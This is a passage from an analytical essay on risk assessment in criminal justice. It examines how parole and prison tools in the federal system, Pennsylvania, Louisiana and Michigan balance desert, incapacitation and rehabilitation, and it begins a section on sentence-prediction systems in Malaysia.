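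At the midpoint of each range, a robber with a very good score serves 30 months and a robber with a poor score serves 66. The risk score accounts for the 36-month difference, which is more than half of the second robber's term. Moving from Category Five to Category Six adds 16 months for someone with a very good score, so risk could make a bigger difference than a one-step increase in the seriousness of the crime.

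The severity axis alone doesn't prove that the table had anything to do with desert, because severity might count only as a sign of future harm, as it might in the sample grid for pretrial hearings. The law behind the table, the Parole Commission and Reorganization Act of 1976, is better evidence. It allowed the commission to release someone only if this would not "depreciate the seriousness of his offense" and would not endanger the public. The first condition is about the crime already committed, although a legislature might also adopt it to maintain respect for the law.

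The commission had largely stopped considering rehabilitation when it set release dates. From 1977 it told most prisoners their expected dates within months of their arrival, before anyone could know whether they had changed. A prisoner could lose the date through misconduct, but reform did little to bring it forward.

### Von Hirsch's objection

Andrew von Hirsch objected that the table still made people serve different terms for equally serious crimes. Two robbers who had done the same harm and were equally to blame could leave prison three years apart because the commission thought one was more likely to reoffend.

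The table also set longer terms for some less serious crimes than for more serious ones. A robber with a poor score served 60 to 72 months, while a person with a very good score who had committed a more serious crime, in Category Six, served 40 to 52. This breaches ordinal proportionality more plainly than unequal terms for equal crimes do.

A limiting retributivist could defend the table by treating the whole row as the range that robbery deserves, but a range of 24 to 72 months is so wide that desert would barely limit the time served. A better defense is that part of the risk score measured something relevant to blame. Von Hirsch accepts a discount for first offenders, so he could accept part of the gap between a robber with a clean record and one with many convictions, but he could not accept extra months for heroin dependence on that ground.

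The commission based the severity rating on what it believed a person had done, which could go beyond the crime in the guilty plea. A man who had pleaded guilty to theft might serve the months the table set for robbery if the commission found that he had used force. So even the part of the table that seems to reflect desert could rest on conduct that no court had established.

Congress abolished parole for federal crimes committed from November 1987 onward, but some states still publish the weights they give to severity and risk. The West Virginia Parole Board's *Regular Case Parole Guidelines* (2024) give 1 point for a low-severity offense and 3 for a high-severity one. The general risk assessment adds from 0 points for very low risk to 5 for very high risk. The largest possible difference in risk therefore counts two and a half times as much as the largest possible difference in severity.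 Because the weights are published, critics can dispute this balance and propose other numbers.

### Pennsylvania's violence forecasts

In 2008, after people on parole shot and killed two police officers, Pennsylvania's governor ordered a review of the parole system. Another parolee committed two more murders soon afterwards. The National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, then paid for a forecasting tool, now known as the Violence Forecast Model, which the statistician Richard Berk developed for the state's parole board.

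The model is a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Each tree is built from a different random sample of past cases and sorts prisoners through a series of questions about facts such as age and earlier charges. It then predicts one of three outcomes: an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for another crime, or no arrest. The outcome that the most trees predict becomes the forecast. Board members also see whether the forecast's reliability is low, medium or high, which depends on how consistently the trees agree. High reliability means that the model would keep making the same forecast, not that the outcome is very likely.

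The "violent" category ran from simple assault to murder, so two prisoners with the same forecast might pose very different dangers. The crime for which someone was in prison was not a useful predictor once the model had the other available facts. Berk (2016), in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, reports that the board had not fully accepted this when the forecasts arrived.

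Board members who kept giving weight to a violent conviction might have misjudged its value as a predictor, or they might have thought that a person convicted of robbery deserved to serve longer than a thief with the same forecast. Berk and Fink (2016), in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Machine Learning Forecasts on Board Decisions*, raised the possibility that with forecasts available, the importance of the original crime "might be discounted relative to past practice". That would be an improvement if the board had been predicting badly, but if it had been judging desert, the forecasts would be displacing that judgment.

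### Setting the cost of each mistake

A forecaster has to decide how bad it is to release someone who then commits a violent crime, compared with holding someone who would not have committed one. Treating the two mistakes as equally bad would make this kind of model almost useless, because only 3.6 percent of the people in Berk's study of rearrests were arrested for a violent crime while under supervision. A model that never predicted violence would be right about 96 percent of the time.

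In Berk's approach, the developers ask officials how many unnecessary detentions they would accept to avoid one violent crime by someone they release. The developers give the rare violent cases extra weight when they build the trees, then test the model on other cases. If the officials answer ten, the developers adjust the weights until the model produces about ten false alarms for each violent offender it misses. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, a report on a similar system for people on probation, lists the ability to weight the two kinds of error differently as one advantage of random forests.

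By the same reasoning as at bail, a ratio of ten to one makes it worth holding anyone whose chance of a violent crime is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent. A prisoner with a 12 percent chance would then get a forecast of violence, even though he would probably never be violent. A board member who took the forecast to mean "more likely than not" would badly overestimate the danger.

Berk's evaluation does not report the ratio chosen for Pennsylvania's parole board, which set how many unnecessary refusals counted as equal to one violent crime. For a retributivist, refusing parole to someone who has already served all he deserves is a worse mistake than refusing it to someone who still deserves another year, but a single ratio gives both mistakes the same weight.

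### What Berk's evaluation found

In the second half of 2012, some prisoners' forecasts were ready in time for their parole interviews and others were not, mostly because of delays in the data. Berk compared the two groups almost as if the board had assigned prisoners to them at random. The groups were alike in most respects, but 54 percent of prisoners with available forecasts had a violent current offense, compared with 34 percent of the others, because staff gave violent cases priority. Berk therefore analyzed violent and nonviolent offenders separately.

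Among 14,283 people up for parole for the first time on their current sentences, the board released 62 percent of those without a forecast and 58 percent of those with one. Berk considers the difference too small to matter much and found no clear change in the overall pattern of releases. The board already had other risk scores, and the new model drew on much of the same information.

Some of the detailed figures suggest that the forecasts had a larger effect on nonviolent offenders. Among those for whom the model predicted violence with high reliability, the board released 54 percent when it did not have the forecast and 39 percent when it did. For violent offenders with the same forecast, the figures were 40 and 41 percent. This is one comparison among many, so the difference could be partly chance. If it is real, the forecasts lengthened imprisonment for the people whose crimes gave the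 least reason to expect a longer term.

Berk also modeled the board's decisions to estimate how forecasts would have changed them in cases where the board had none. He estimated that the board would have refused parole to 17 percent of the people it released and released 48 percent of those it refused. He warns against taking these figures literally. They imply a release rate of about 70 percent, but the actual rate with forecasts was 58 percent. The model also misclassified about three in ten of the board's decisions, which by itself would produce many apparent reversals.

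Berk compared rearrests within two years in 10,381 first-time parole cases from before and after the forecasts became generally available. The odds of an arrest for a nonviolent crime, compared with no arrest, fell by 19 percent, and the odds of an arrest for a violent crime fell by 34 percent. Based on his starting rates, that means roughly four fewer people arrested for nonviolent crimes and one fewer for violent crimes per hundred people released.

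Those are worthwhile reductions if the forecasts caused them. Berk knew of no other reform at the same time but accepts that changes in prisons or supervision could have inflated the results. It is also odd that such modest changes in the board's decisions would have such a large effect, though he suggests that the board's decisions may have changed more after the introductory months. Because the study counts arrests only among people the board released, it cannot show how many crimes the board prevented and how many it postponed by keeping people in prison longer.

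### What Pennsylvania's board uses now

The Pennsylvania Department of Corrections' *Sentinel Event Reviews of Parolee Homicides* (2019) confirm that the board had been using the forecasts since 2013. The department wrote the review after prosecutors charged five parolees with killings that took place within three months. In response, it also gave the forecasts to parole agents. The agents applied them alongside an older risk tool, reviewed how each person was doing, and moved more than 800 people to closer supervision.

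Since January 2023 the board has had to consider the Pennsylvania Code's *Parole Guidelines* (2022), which do not mention the violence forecasts. The guidelines combine a score from the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, the 54-item risk questionnaire, with a score for preparedness for release. Prisoners get one preparedness point for each of eleven favorable facts, which include completing required programs, going a year without misconduct, being free from drug dependence, accepting responsibility and having a stable plan for life outside. A prisoner needs 8 points for medium preparedness and 10 for high.

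| Risk of reoffending | Low preparedness (0–7) | Medium preparedness (8–9) | High preparedness (10–11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | refuse | refuse | grant |
| Medium | refuse | grant if nonviolent, refuse if violent | grant |
| Low | refuse | grant | grant |

The guidelines distinguish between crimes in only one of the nine recommendations, which depends on whether the person counts as a violent offender. An earlier conviction within the past ten years can also earn someone that label, so even this recommendation may have more to do with danger than with what the current crime deserves. Board members may depart from the recommendation if they record a reason.

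Risk changes the recommendation only for people with medium preparedness. The guidelines recommend release for a high-risk prisoner with 10 points and recommend against it for a low-risk prisoner with 7. Suppose the burglar has served his two-year minimum, scores as high risk and is still dependent on amphetamines. He has already lost one point for preparedness, and if he loses another, the guidelines will not recommend his release. An equally guilty burglar who scores as low risk can lose three points and still get a recommendation for release.

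Neither incapacitation alone nor desert can easily explain keeping the low-risk prisoner with 7 points in prison. Rehabilitation explains it better, since many of the points are for progress in prison. Discipline is another explanation, because the law behind the guidelines requires the sentencing commission to encourage good conduct and participation in programs. Either way, this tool does not fit the claim that risk assessment pushes rehabilitation aside.

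Critics could still ask what rehabilitation means here. Eaglin, in *Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment*, argues that the word once meant reform and a return to society, but came to mean managing behavior through surveillance as officials adopted technical tools. Pennsylvania's list partly supports her argument. Prisoners get credit for taking prescribed medication and staying out of trouble, which they can do without any change of outlook. But the list also includes insight, motivation and responsibility, which are closer to the older meaning.

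### Who decides what a prisoner deserves

The Pennsylvania Parole Board's *Making Parole Decisions* calls the sentencing court "the arbiter of just punishment" and says that the board should defer to it. On this view, a tool for parole boards can leave out desert for much the same reason as a tool for bail judges, because the court decides what a person deserves at sentencing, which comes after bail and before parole.

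This works only if the court's decision covers the whole period that the board controls. A negative retributivist has no objection to releasing the burglar after two years if he deserves four, but if he deserves only two, every month after that needs some other justification, and a forecast of rearrest cannot make it deserved. The judge sets a minimum and a maximum but doesn't say which of them measures desert. A limiting retributivist would accept any term between them, but Pennsylvania requires the maximum to be at least double the minimum, which guarantees a wide range whether or not the crime justifies one.

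The law also makes it hard for the board to leave desert to the judge. The board must consider the nature and circumstances of the crime, the recommendations of the judge and prosecutor, and the victim's views. All of these may be relevant to risk, but a court would also consider them when deciding how much punishment a crime deserves.

New York courts have held that the parole board's role is not to resentence prisoners, according to *Evaluation as the Proper Function of the Parole Board* (2013). Yet prisoners convicted of the most serious violent felonies alleged in a federal lawsuit, *Graziano v. Pataki*, that the board kept denying them parole solely because of their crimes. State law gives the board some basis for these denials, since it forbids a release that would "so deprecate the seriousness of his crime as to undermine respect for law".

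In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) use machine learning to predict arrests and measure the costs of what they call non-risk-based decision-making by New York's board. Their method can identify prisoners the board could safely have released. But if the board refused some of them because their crimes were serious, it was applying the law, and Laqueur and Copus count those refusals as a cost. They could answer that the judge had already taken seriousness into account in the sentence. Whether the refusals were mistakes depends on whether the judge or the board should decide desert, which better predictions cannot settle.

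Because the commission had published the numbers in the federal table, von Hirsch could calculate how many months risk added to a robbery sentence. Pennsylvania's forecasts give no guidance on how much weight the crime itself should get. A board member with a forecast of "no arrest" could still refuse parole because the crime was terrible, or ignore the crime entirely. Louisiana has gone further than either system by making a low risk score a condition of parole.

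Leaving desert to the board lets members respond to details that a table ignores, such as whether a robber threatened a child. A published weight may also be no better justified than one a board member applies privately. The federal researchers based their weights largely on past decisions, so the table preserved the old board's balance between severity and risk, whether or not it was justified. But prisoners and legislators could see that balance and argue for changing it, which is much harder when each board member decides separately.

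### Could a risk score measure desert?

In 2024 the philosophers Toby Napoletano and Hanna Kiri Gunn asked whether any form of retributivism could accommodate risk scores. They write about sentencing, but the use they consider most promising, reducing a sentence, resembles early release.

They turn to a form of character-based retributivism in which the act matters too. Suppose a burglary deserves up to four years, and a prisoner scores low because he rejects crime, works steadily and no longer sees his old friends. Those facts might show that he deserves less than four years. The score would then support early release on grounds of desert, even though its designers built it to predict arrests.

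Napoletano and Gunn conclude that this fails with present tools, because people deserve credit or blame only for the parts of their character they are responsible for, and the tools do not separate risk that a person is responsible for from risk that he is not. Their argument requires only that some people's responsibility for their character is seriously limited, and they think such cases may be common.

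According to the Pennsylvania Parole Board, the questionnaire the state uses includes items on support for crime and poor use of free time, but also on relatives with criminal records, a high-crime neighborhood and arrests before the age of 16. One prisoner might score 36 mainly because he approves of stealing and has lost several jobs through his own fault. Another might score 36 because of his family, his neighborhood and a childhood arrest. A parole board that treated the score as a measure of bad character would blame them equally.

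Low scores can mislead in the same way. A sixty-year-old burglar with a bad hip is less likely to commit another burglary, but his age and health don't make him more deserving of early release than the other prisoners.

Designers could try to fix this by scoring the two kinds of risk separately. They would need to decide which items a person is responsible for, and many are hard to classify. For example, a man may approve of theft because everyone he knew as a child did. Separating the scores is even harder with a random forest, because it combines facts across many trees and assigns no fixed number of points to each fact.

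Timing is also a problem, because a parole board assesses someone years after the crime, when his character may have changed. If he deserves punishment for the character he showed in the burglary, later improvement cannot reduce what he deserves. A current risk score is relevant to desert only if desert depends on what he is like now. A retributivist who accepts that must explain why the burglary should still set the upper limit on his punishment.

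Pennsylvania's preparedness score comes closer than its risk score to what Napoletano and Gunn's argument requires. A prisoner can take some credit for accepting responsibility and for going a year without misconduct, each of which earns him one point. But he also gets one point for a stable release plan, which the guidelines define as support from family or the community. A man whose relatives are dead or in prison may be unable to earn that point, however much he has changed.

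## Louisiana and the federal prisons: tools built for rehabilitation

Pennsylvania's guidelines recommend parole even for a high-risk prisoner who has made enough progress. Since August 2024, Louisiana has barred parole for any prisoner with a moderate or high risk score, however many courses he completes, even though the score comes from a tool designed to direct treatment.

### The risk-need-responsivity model

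The Canadian psychologists Donald Andrews and James Bonta set out the risk-need-responsivity model with colleagues in 1990, and it became the standard theory of treatment in North American corrections. Under the risk principle, staff give the most intensive treatment to the people most likely to reoffend and leave low-risk people largely alone. Under the need principle, treatment should address the changeable problems that contribute to a person's offending, such as drug dependence or friends who commit crimes. Under the responsivity principle, staff should teach in a way that the person can learn from, so a man who cannot read should not get a course that relies on a workbook.

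The burglar from the invented case would get a place in a program before a low-risk thief, and the program would address his amphetamine use and unemployment.

In *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an article from Louisiana State University, Rhett Covington, an official in Louisiana's corrections department, explains the advice to leave low-risk people alone. Close supervision, he says, takes them away from the jobs and social life that keep them out of trouble.

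The model doesn't measure blame. It assigns the most help to people with the worst prospects, who often have the worst records, which will seem backward to anyone who thinks of help as a reward. It doesn't determine how long anyone should spend in prison, so a judge could set a sentence entirely by desert and the prison could still use the model while the person serves it.

### Finding out what treatment changes

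A tool that serves this model needs dynamic factors, and staff must rescore people as those factors change. In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) argue that such a tool also needs evidence about causes, which most tools lack.

They trace the problem to the way the tools developed. In the 1970s designers began using regression, a statistical method that finds which recorded facts correlate with later arrests and how much weight to give each. This favored static facts such as age and criminal history, which predicted well but which treatment could not change. From the 1980s designers added needs such as unemployment and drug use, even though many of these predicted less well. But they kept the same statistical method, which does not show whether a fact causes rearrest or only correlates with it.

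Barabas and colleagues borrow an example from the researchers Prins and Reich. Heavy policing in a neighborhood leads to more rearrests and makes residents resent the police. A questionnaire may record that resentment as an antisocial attitude. The attitude then predicts rearrest, but a course that changes it won't reduce rearrests if the policing stays the same.

The same difficulty affects more ordinary needs. Suppose 60 percent of prisoners without a job are rearrested after release, compared with 40 percent of those with one, and a prison finds jobs for 100 who have none. If unemployment causes the whole difference, about 20 fewer of them will be rearrested. If drug dependence causes most of it, and also led them to lose their previous jobs, the reduction might be only 4. A tool that gives points for unemployment would lower each of the 100 prisoners' scores by the same amount in either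 case.

Barabas and colleagues therefore want more experiments that randomly assign people to a program and compare their outcomes with those of others. They cite a survey in which only 16 percent of evaluations of American criminal justice programs used this method. They would use machine learning to suggest possible causes to test, rather than to score individuals.

They also warn that regression can miss causes that nearly all prisoners share. If almost everyone in a prison grew up poor, poverty won't distinguish those who return from those who don't, even if it contributed to all their crimes. Treatment plans then concentrate on attitudes and choices, because those differ between prisoners.

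Their case against prediction goes too far. The risk principle is itself a claim about the effects of treatment, and some evidence supports it, including an analysis Collins describes in which programs helped high-risk offenders but not low-risk ones. A prison with 50 places and 500 applicants can use a score to choose whom to admit without knowing what caused anyone's crimes, but it needs causal evidence to decide what those 50 people should do in the program.

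### Why Louisiana built TIGER

Louisiana had one of the highest imprisonment rates in the world when it received a $1.75 million federal grant for this work. Ed Shihadeh, a sociologist at Louisiana State University, and Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who taught there, developed the tool with the corrections department. They called it TIGER, for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. ProPublica and the local outlet Verite News investigated the tool in 2025. Nordyke told ProPublica that "the whole purpose of this was to slow down the revolving door," and that the prisons would give the highest-risk people a great deal of counseling, therapy and job training.

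LSU says TIGER is at least 80 percent accurate and that the 13-question form it replaced was 62 percent accurate. If accuracy here means the share of correct predictions, the old form was only slightly more accurate than predicting that nobody would return to prison. That prediction would have been right 53 to 58 percent of the time, since 42 to 47 percent of people released on parole in Louisiana returned within five years. The old form also put most prisoners in the middle of its scale, which Shihadeh called "the maybe curve". Shihadeh said almost no one got out because a middling score gave the parole board little reason to release anyone. TIGER used records of more than 100,000 people released over 15 years and placed most prisoners toward the low-risk end.

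The designers expected the scores to help people leave prison as well as get treatment. Andrew Hundley, who received a life sentence for a murder at the age of 15, won parole in 2016 with the help of a low score that the team calculated for his hearing. In 15 years of records, Nordyke found no one convicted of second-degree murder who had returned to prison. He said a murderer would be a safer neighbor than a drug user or a drunk driver. The murderers in those records were probably old by the time they got out, and officials had chosen whom to release. Still, the murderer is the safest of the three to release on Nordyke's figures, even though he deserves the longest sentence on any theory of desert.

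Louisiana's prison population fell by almost a quarter between 2017 and 2021. A package of laws in 2017 made more prisoners eligible for release, so the population would probably have fallen even without TIGER. LSU gives the tool too much credit by linking it to the fall and to savings of more than $150 million a year.

TIGER rates a prisoner's risk of returning to prison and assesses needs such as mental health and substance abuse. ProPublica reports that the risk rating is based mostly on the prisoner's past, including his crimes, his age at first arrest, his work history, any marijuana convictions and any earlier failures on parole. Parole officers use the needs results to decide what help to offer. Under the risk-need-responsivity model, the needs results guide the choice of treatment, but Louisiana's parole law now depends on the risk rating.

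### The 2024 law

Jeff Landry became governor in January 2024 after campaigning against early release, and called a special legislative session on crime. One new law abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after August 1 of that year. People already in prison came under Act 11, which Senator Patrick McMath wrote. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists its conditions. A prisoner must have gone 36 months without a major disciplinary offense. He must have completed 100 hours of pre-release programming where the prison offers it, any drug treatment he needs, and a literacy, education or job course. He must also have a low-risk rating.

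The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) shows that most of these conditions were already in the law, but they applied only to parole by majority vote, with a shorter disciplinary period. A prisoner who did not meet them could still get parole if the panel was unanimous.

| Prisoner | Before August 2024 | From August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, meets the other conditions | parole by majority vote | parole by unanimous vote |
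| Moderate or high risk | parole by unanimous vote | no parole |

The legislature changed the decision rule but not the score. A man whom TIGER rated as moderate on July 31 had the same rating on August 1, but he had lost any chance of parole. Nordyke's team could not have prevented this with a fairer or more accurate formula.

The threshold also came to be used for a different purpose. A man who scores one point too high gets counseling he didn't need if staff use the cutoff to allocate counseling, but he can spend years longer in prison if it controls parole. Officials choosing a threshold for parole would have to weigh those years against the crimes they hoped to prevent, as in the bail examples. Act 11 doesn't specify what chance of reoffending counts as low. It also doesn't name TIGER, and requires only a "validated risk assessment instrument" approved by the corrections secretary. The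 secretary could therefore approve a tool that gives credit for progress in prison without new legislation.

### Calvin Alexander's canceled hearing

ProPublica describes how the rule affected Calvin Alexander, who was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair. In prison he had trained for a trade, signed up for drug treatment and finished an anger management course, and he had no recent disciplinary offenses. The parole board was due to hear his case in September 2024, and his daughter had prepared a room for him. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to say he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk.

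Part of the reason was a parole violation from a drug possession case in 1994. Alexander said he had been drinking and had stayed out after curfew. Thirty years later the violation still counted heavily in his score, and he could do nothing to lower the score.

Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record, but his hearing was in 2021. The warden praised his work on his addiction, and a board member asked him whether the tool might be wrong about him. Allen said that it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Almost four years later he was sober, drove a truck for a living and had not violated his parole. His success doesn't prove that the score was mistaken, because many people with a moderate rating would stay out of trouble. It does show what a hearing could add. (ProPublica attributes Allen's rating partly to write-ups for contraband, including a pencil sharpener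 and $2 worth of sugar, so misconduct in prison may raise a score that progress cannot lower.)

If 40 of every 100 people with a moderate rating would reoffend, the new rule would keep all 100 in prison, because the tool cannot identify the 40. A board could try to identify them using facts that the tool leaves out, such as failing eyesight or a completed drug course. It might do this badly, since the studies of bail judges found that officials often misjudge risk. But the designers chose TIGER's inputs to work across a whole prison system, so they may not suit an unusual prisoner, such as a blind man of 70.

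Even someone who cares only about preventing crime should hesitate over this case. In early 2026 ProPublica put the cost of a year in a Louisiana state prison at about $37,000 and a year of parole supervision at about $2,200. Alexander had about five years left when the investigation appeared, so holding him will cost Louisiana about $174,000 more than supervising him. His medical care probably adds to that. The money might be well spent on a man who would otherwise commit several robberies, but it is hard to believe that Alexander would.

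The corrections department said that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high risk ratings, though some were ineligible for parole anyway. Between August 1 and December 13, 2024, the parole board canceled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores.

### The state's reasons

McMath told a Senate committee that the board was receiving so many unrealistic petitions that the most deserving prisoners had to wait, and that the bill would make the system more efficient. ProPublica found that the board's caseload of hearings fell by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023. That weakens McMath's argument but doesn't refute it, since applications can pile up while a board hears fewer of them. A quick check for hopeless cases would save time, but the Louisiana rule also excludes people like Allen, whom the board had been releasing by unanimous vote.

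Landry also called early release a slap in the face to crime victims, which could be an argument from desert. If Alexander deserved 20 years, a positive retributivist might say that parole after about 15 punishes him too little. That argument supports abolishing parole, as Louisiana did for new crimes, but it does not support a risk test. Two men who committed the same crime deserve the same punishment, but under Act 11 one can leave earlier than the other because TIGER rates him as low risk.

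The other reason was safety. "The revolving door is insulting," Landry told lawmakers, using the same image as Nordyke for a rule with the opposite effect. Landry said prison programs were failing and the people released kept coming back. According to the state's figures, 22.2 percent of people released on parole returned within five years, compared with 40.3 percent of those who served their full terms. Some of that gap exists because boards chose safer people to release, so it doesn't prove that parole made anyone safer, but it does suggest that the boards chose fairly well.

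In the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the chair also makes this argument, citing a similar figure, about 23 percent, as evidence that "careful, individualized reviews" work. Act 11 ended the chance of such a review for prisoners with moderate and high ratings.

Incapacitation explains the risk condition better than desert or rehabilitation does. Yet Act 11 still gives rehabilitation a role, because even a low-risk prisoner must complete the courses. The legislature made reform necessary for parole but no longer enough. It also still rewards education in other ways. Bell (2026), in *New Louisiana law allows incarcerated people to get time off*, reports a law that reduces the sentences of prisoners who earn an associate's degree. This incentive is of little use to Alexander, who left school in the fourth grade and cannot read.

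Act 11 may be open to challenge in court. The U.S. Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it, and the legal scholar Sonja Starr told ProPublica that Act 11 appears to do so, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence. But the Louisiana Court of Appeal (2012) upheld an earlier change to parole eligibility, reasoning that a change can disadvantage a prisoner without increasing the penalty. A court could distinguish that case because it concerned how much of a sentence a prisoner had to serve before parole, whereas Alexander can do nothing to become eligible. The low-risk condition was still in the statute (Louisiana Legislature, *RS 15:574.2*) in July 2026.

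### How far releases fell

The parole board released 858 people in the two years before Landry took office and 185 in the two years after, according to ProPublica. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in release fell from about 48 percent to 26 percent. At the old rate, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases, so fewer hearings and a lower release rate both contributed to the drop.

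The risk rule caused only part of this. Act 11 also requires three years of good conduct and a unanimous vote, and Landry has appointed five of the board's seven members. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, adds that the 2017 laws produced a temporary surge in releases, after which a larger share of the remaining prisoners were serving time for violent and sexual crimes. No published figure separates the effect of the risk scores from these other factors.

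Even at a hearing, a low-risk prisoner's progress may count for little. Two anonymous defense lawyers told ProPublica that they used to present a client's degrees and Bible study, but that the board now cares only about the crime in the police report and whether the victim objects. These lawyers have lost their recent cases, so they are not neutral. If they are right, though, the state now uses risk to decide who gets a hearing and something closer to desert to decide who gets out.

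*Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) cites a forecast by the Crime and Justice Institute, a research organization, that the restrictions on parole will double the state's prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion of new prisons. Most of that growth would presumably come from abolishing parole for new crimes, but the tool that LSU credited with helping to reduce the prison population is now also one of the things keeping people in prison.

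### PATTERN and the First Step Act

The First Step Act of 2018 suggests that Louisiana had a choice in its approach. The Act required the Justice Department to develop a risk and needs assessment for federal prisoners, reassess them regularly, and rely on signs of progress that could reasonably be expected to change in prison. The department released the risk tool, called PATTERN, in 2019 and has revised it since. PATTERN predicts whether someone will be rearrested or return to federal prison within three years of release. It has separate formulas for men and women, and for violent crime and crime in general, and it rates each person as minimum, low, medium or high risk.

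The 2022 version has 15 items. Some are static, such as criminal history, earlier escapes and whether the current offense was violent or sexual. The dynamic items include recent misconduct, the time since the last incident, drug treatment, education, prison work and the number of programs completed. Almost everything Alexander did to prepare for his hearing would have improved his score.

Age is harder to classify. It changes, so a prisoner's score can fall as he gets older, but he can't speed that up. Age and criminal history also carry some of the largest point values. A young man with a long record could therefore complete many courses and still be rated high risk, while an older man might drop a level mostly by waiting.

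Prisoners earn 10 days of time credits for every 30 days they take part in approved programs and activities. Those at minimum or low risk earn another 5 days if their risk level has not risen over two assessments. Over 360 days, a medium-risk prisoner would earn 120 days of credit, and a low-risk prisoner who qualifies for the extra days would earn 180. Credits can start supervised release up to a year early, and further credits can move someone to home confinement or a halfway house sooner.

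Normally, only prisoners at minimum or low risk can use their credits. A prisoner at medium or high risk must first lower his risk level or persuade the warden that he has made a good-faith effort and would not be a danger. This test is demanding, but Alexander would have had a way to meet it.

The credits fit poorly with the risk-need-responsivity model, under which high-risk people should get the most treatment. Under the act, high-risk people earn credits more slowly and may never be able to use them, so they have the least reason to sign up. Congress had an obvious reason to favor low-risk people, since releasing them early is safer. But it used the same score to direct treatment, which should go mostly to high-risk people, and to control release, which favors low-risk people.

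The act also bars people convicted of dozens of listed offenses, including murder and many sexual crimes, from earning time credits, whatever their risk level. Rehabilitation can't explain these exclusions, because a murderer may benefit from a course as much as a thief does. Risk scores can't explain them either, because an excluded person may be at the minimum risk level. The exclusions would make sense if Congress believed that these crimes deserve the full term, but fear of a single notorious release would have led to much the same list.

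Official reviews have found problems with both the formula and its use. In 2021 the National Institute of Justice reported that PATTERN overpredicted general reoffending by many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Bureau of Prisons lacked the data to show whether staff were completing assessments on time. The office also criticized the bureau's plans for evaluating its programs.

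That last criticism matters most for rehabilitation. A prisoner who completes a course gets a lower score because people who completed courses in the past reoffended less. The courses may have changed them, or they may already have been the prisoners most determined to stay out of prison. If the second explanation is right, a prisoner who enrolls only to earn credits will lower his score without lowering his risk. Barabas and colleagues' experiments could show which explanation is right, which can't be determined from the tool's own accuracy statistics.

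### Michigan's pilot for security levels

On December 1, 2026, Michigan began testing a new system for deciding how securely to hold each prisoner. The state has four general security levels, numbered I, II, IV and V. Prisoners at higher levels move around less and have closer supervision. According to the corrections department's announcement, reprinted in WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, the system is meant to make staff and prisoners safer. The department cites a 77 percent rise in assaults on staff in American prisons between 2019 and 2024. It developed the system with Recidiviz, a technology nonprofit working with criminal justice agencies in 19 states. The department is testing the system at selected men's prisons before deciding whether to use it more widely.

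The department expects the system to predict future violence about 30 percent more accurately. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) describes the 30 percent as a target for reducing the risk of violence, which is a different and much more ambitious goal, because a better forecast prevents an assault only if staff use it well.

Michigan's classification rules aim to prevent violence inside the prison rather than crime after release. They treat classification much as the Supreme Court treated detention before trial. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Michigan Administrative Code* says that a security level is "not a punitive or disciplinary sanction". On that view, desert has no place in the tool. A murderer who has been peaceful for 20 years can live at a lower security level (Level I) than a thief who attacks other prisoners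 (Level V).

The department calls the tool "dynamic" because it will use current data instead of waiting for scheduled reviews. Dynamic inputs are usually a sign that a tool is connected to rehabilitation, but they may not be here. Staff who want to predict whether a man will start a fight next week have good reason to look at what he did last week, even if they have no plan to change him.

Security levels can still affect rehabilitation. The Michigan Department of Corrections says that violence prevention courses are available at every general level, but that people at lower levels may have more access to job training and higher education. Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform, a Michigan advocacy group, told Daily Press that this is backwards. The risk-need-responsivity model supports his complaint if the people most likely to be violent in prison are also the most likely to reoffend.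 The department has begun to respond, announcing in *MDOC prioritizes prisoner behavior through new evidence based programming strategies* (2026) that it would move more programming staff to the higher levels.

There is also a case for stricter classification. CBS News quotes Byron Osborn, president of the officers' union, telling the news outlet Bridge that prisons are unsafe because the state holds people at lower security levels than their behavior warrants. Violence harms prisoners too, and few people can study where they are afraid.

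In *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, Cartwright (2026) notes that the announcement doesn't explain which facts go into the assessments, how the department calculated the 30 percent, whether staff can override a result or how the state will check for bias. The announcement also doesn't call the tool artificial intelligence, though Recidiviz uses that term for its wider platform.

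It also does not mention parole, where a security classification can matter a great deal. Crampton described a young man who had passed his earliest release date but did not get parole because the prison still listed him as a gang member. A new review found that he had left the gang years before. The prison took him off the list, and he joined a program and went home.

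## Systems that predict the sentence a judge would give

The tools described so far forecast what a defendant or prisoner will do, but courts in Malaysia and China also use systems that forecast the sentence a judge would give. The designers collect past cases, record the facts of each and the sentence the judge imposed, and fit a model to predict that sentence from the facts. The model then estimates the sentence for a new case.

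This design more plausibly measures desert than any risk score does. The nine months a judge gave someone like the burglar in the invented case might reflect how much that person was to blame. Whether it does depends on why judges chose the sentences in the data.

### The first hearings in Sabah

In February 2020 a court in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of the Malaysian state of Sabah, sentenced two men with the help of a tool from Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by the neighboring state of Sarawak. The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020) described the aim as parity in sentencing. At first the tool covered only drug possession and rape.

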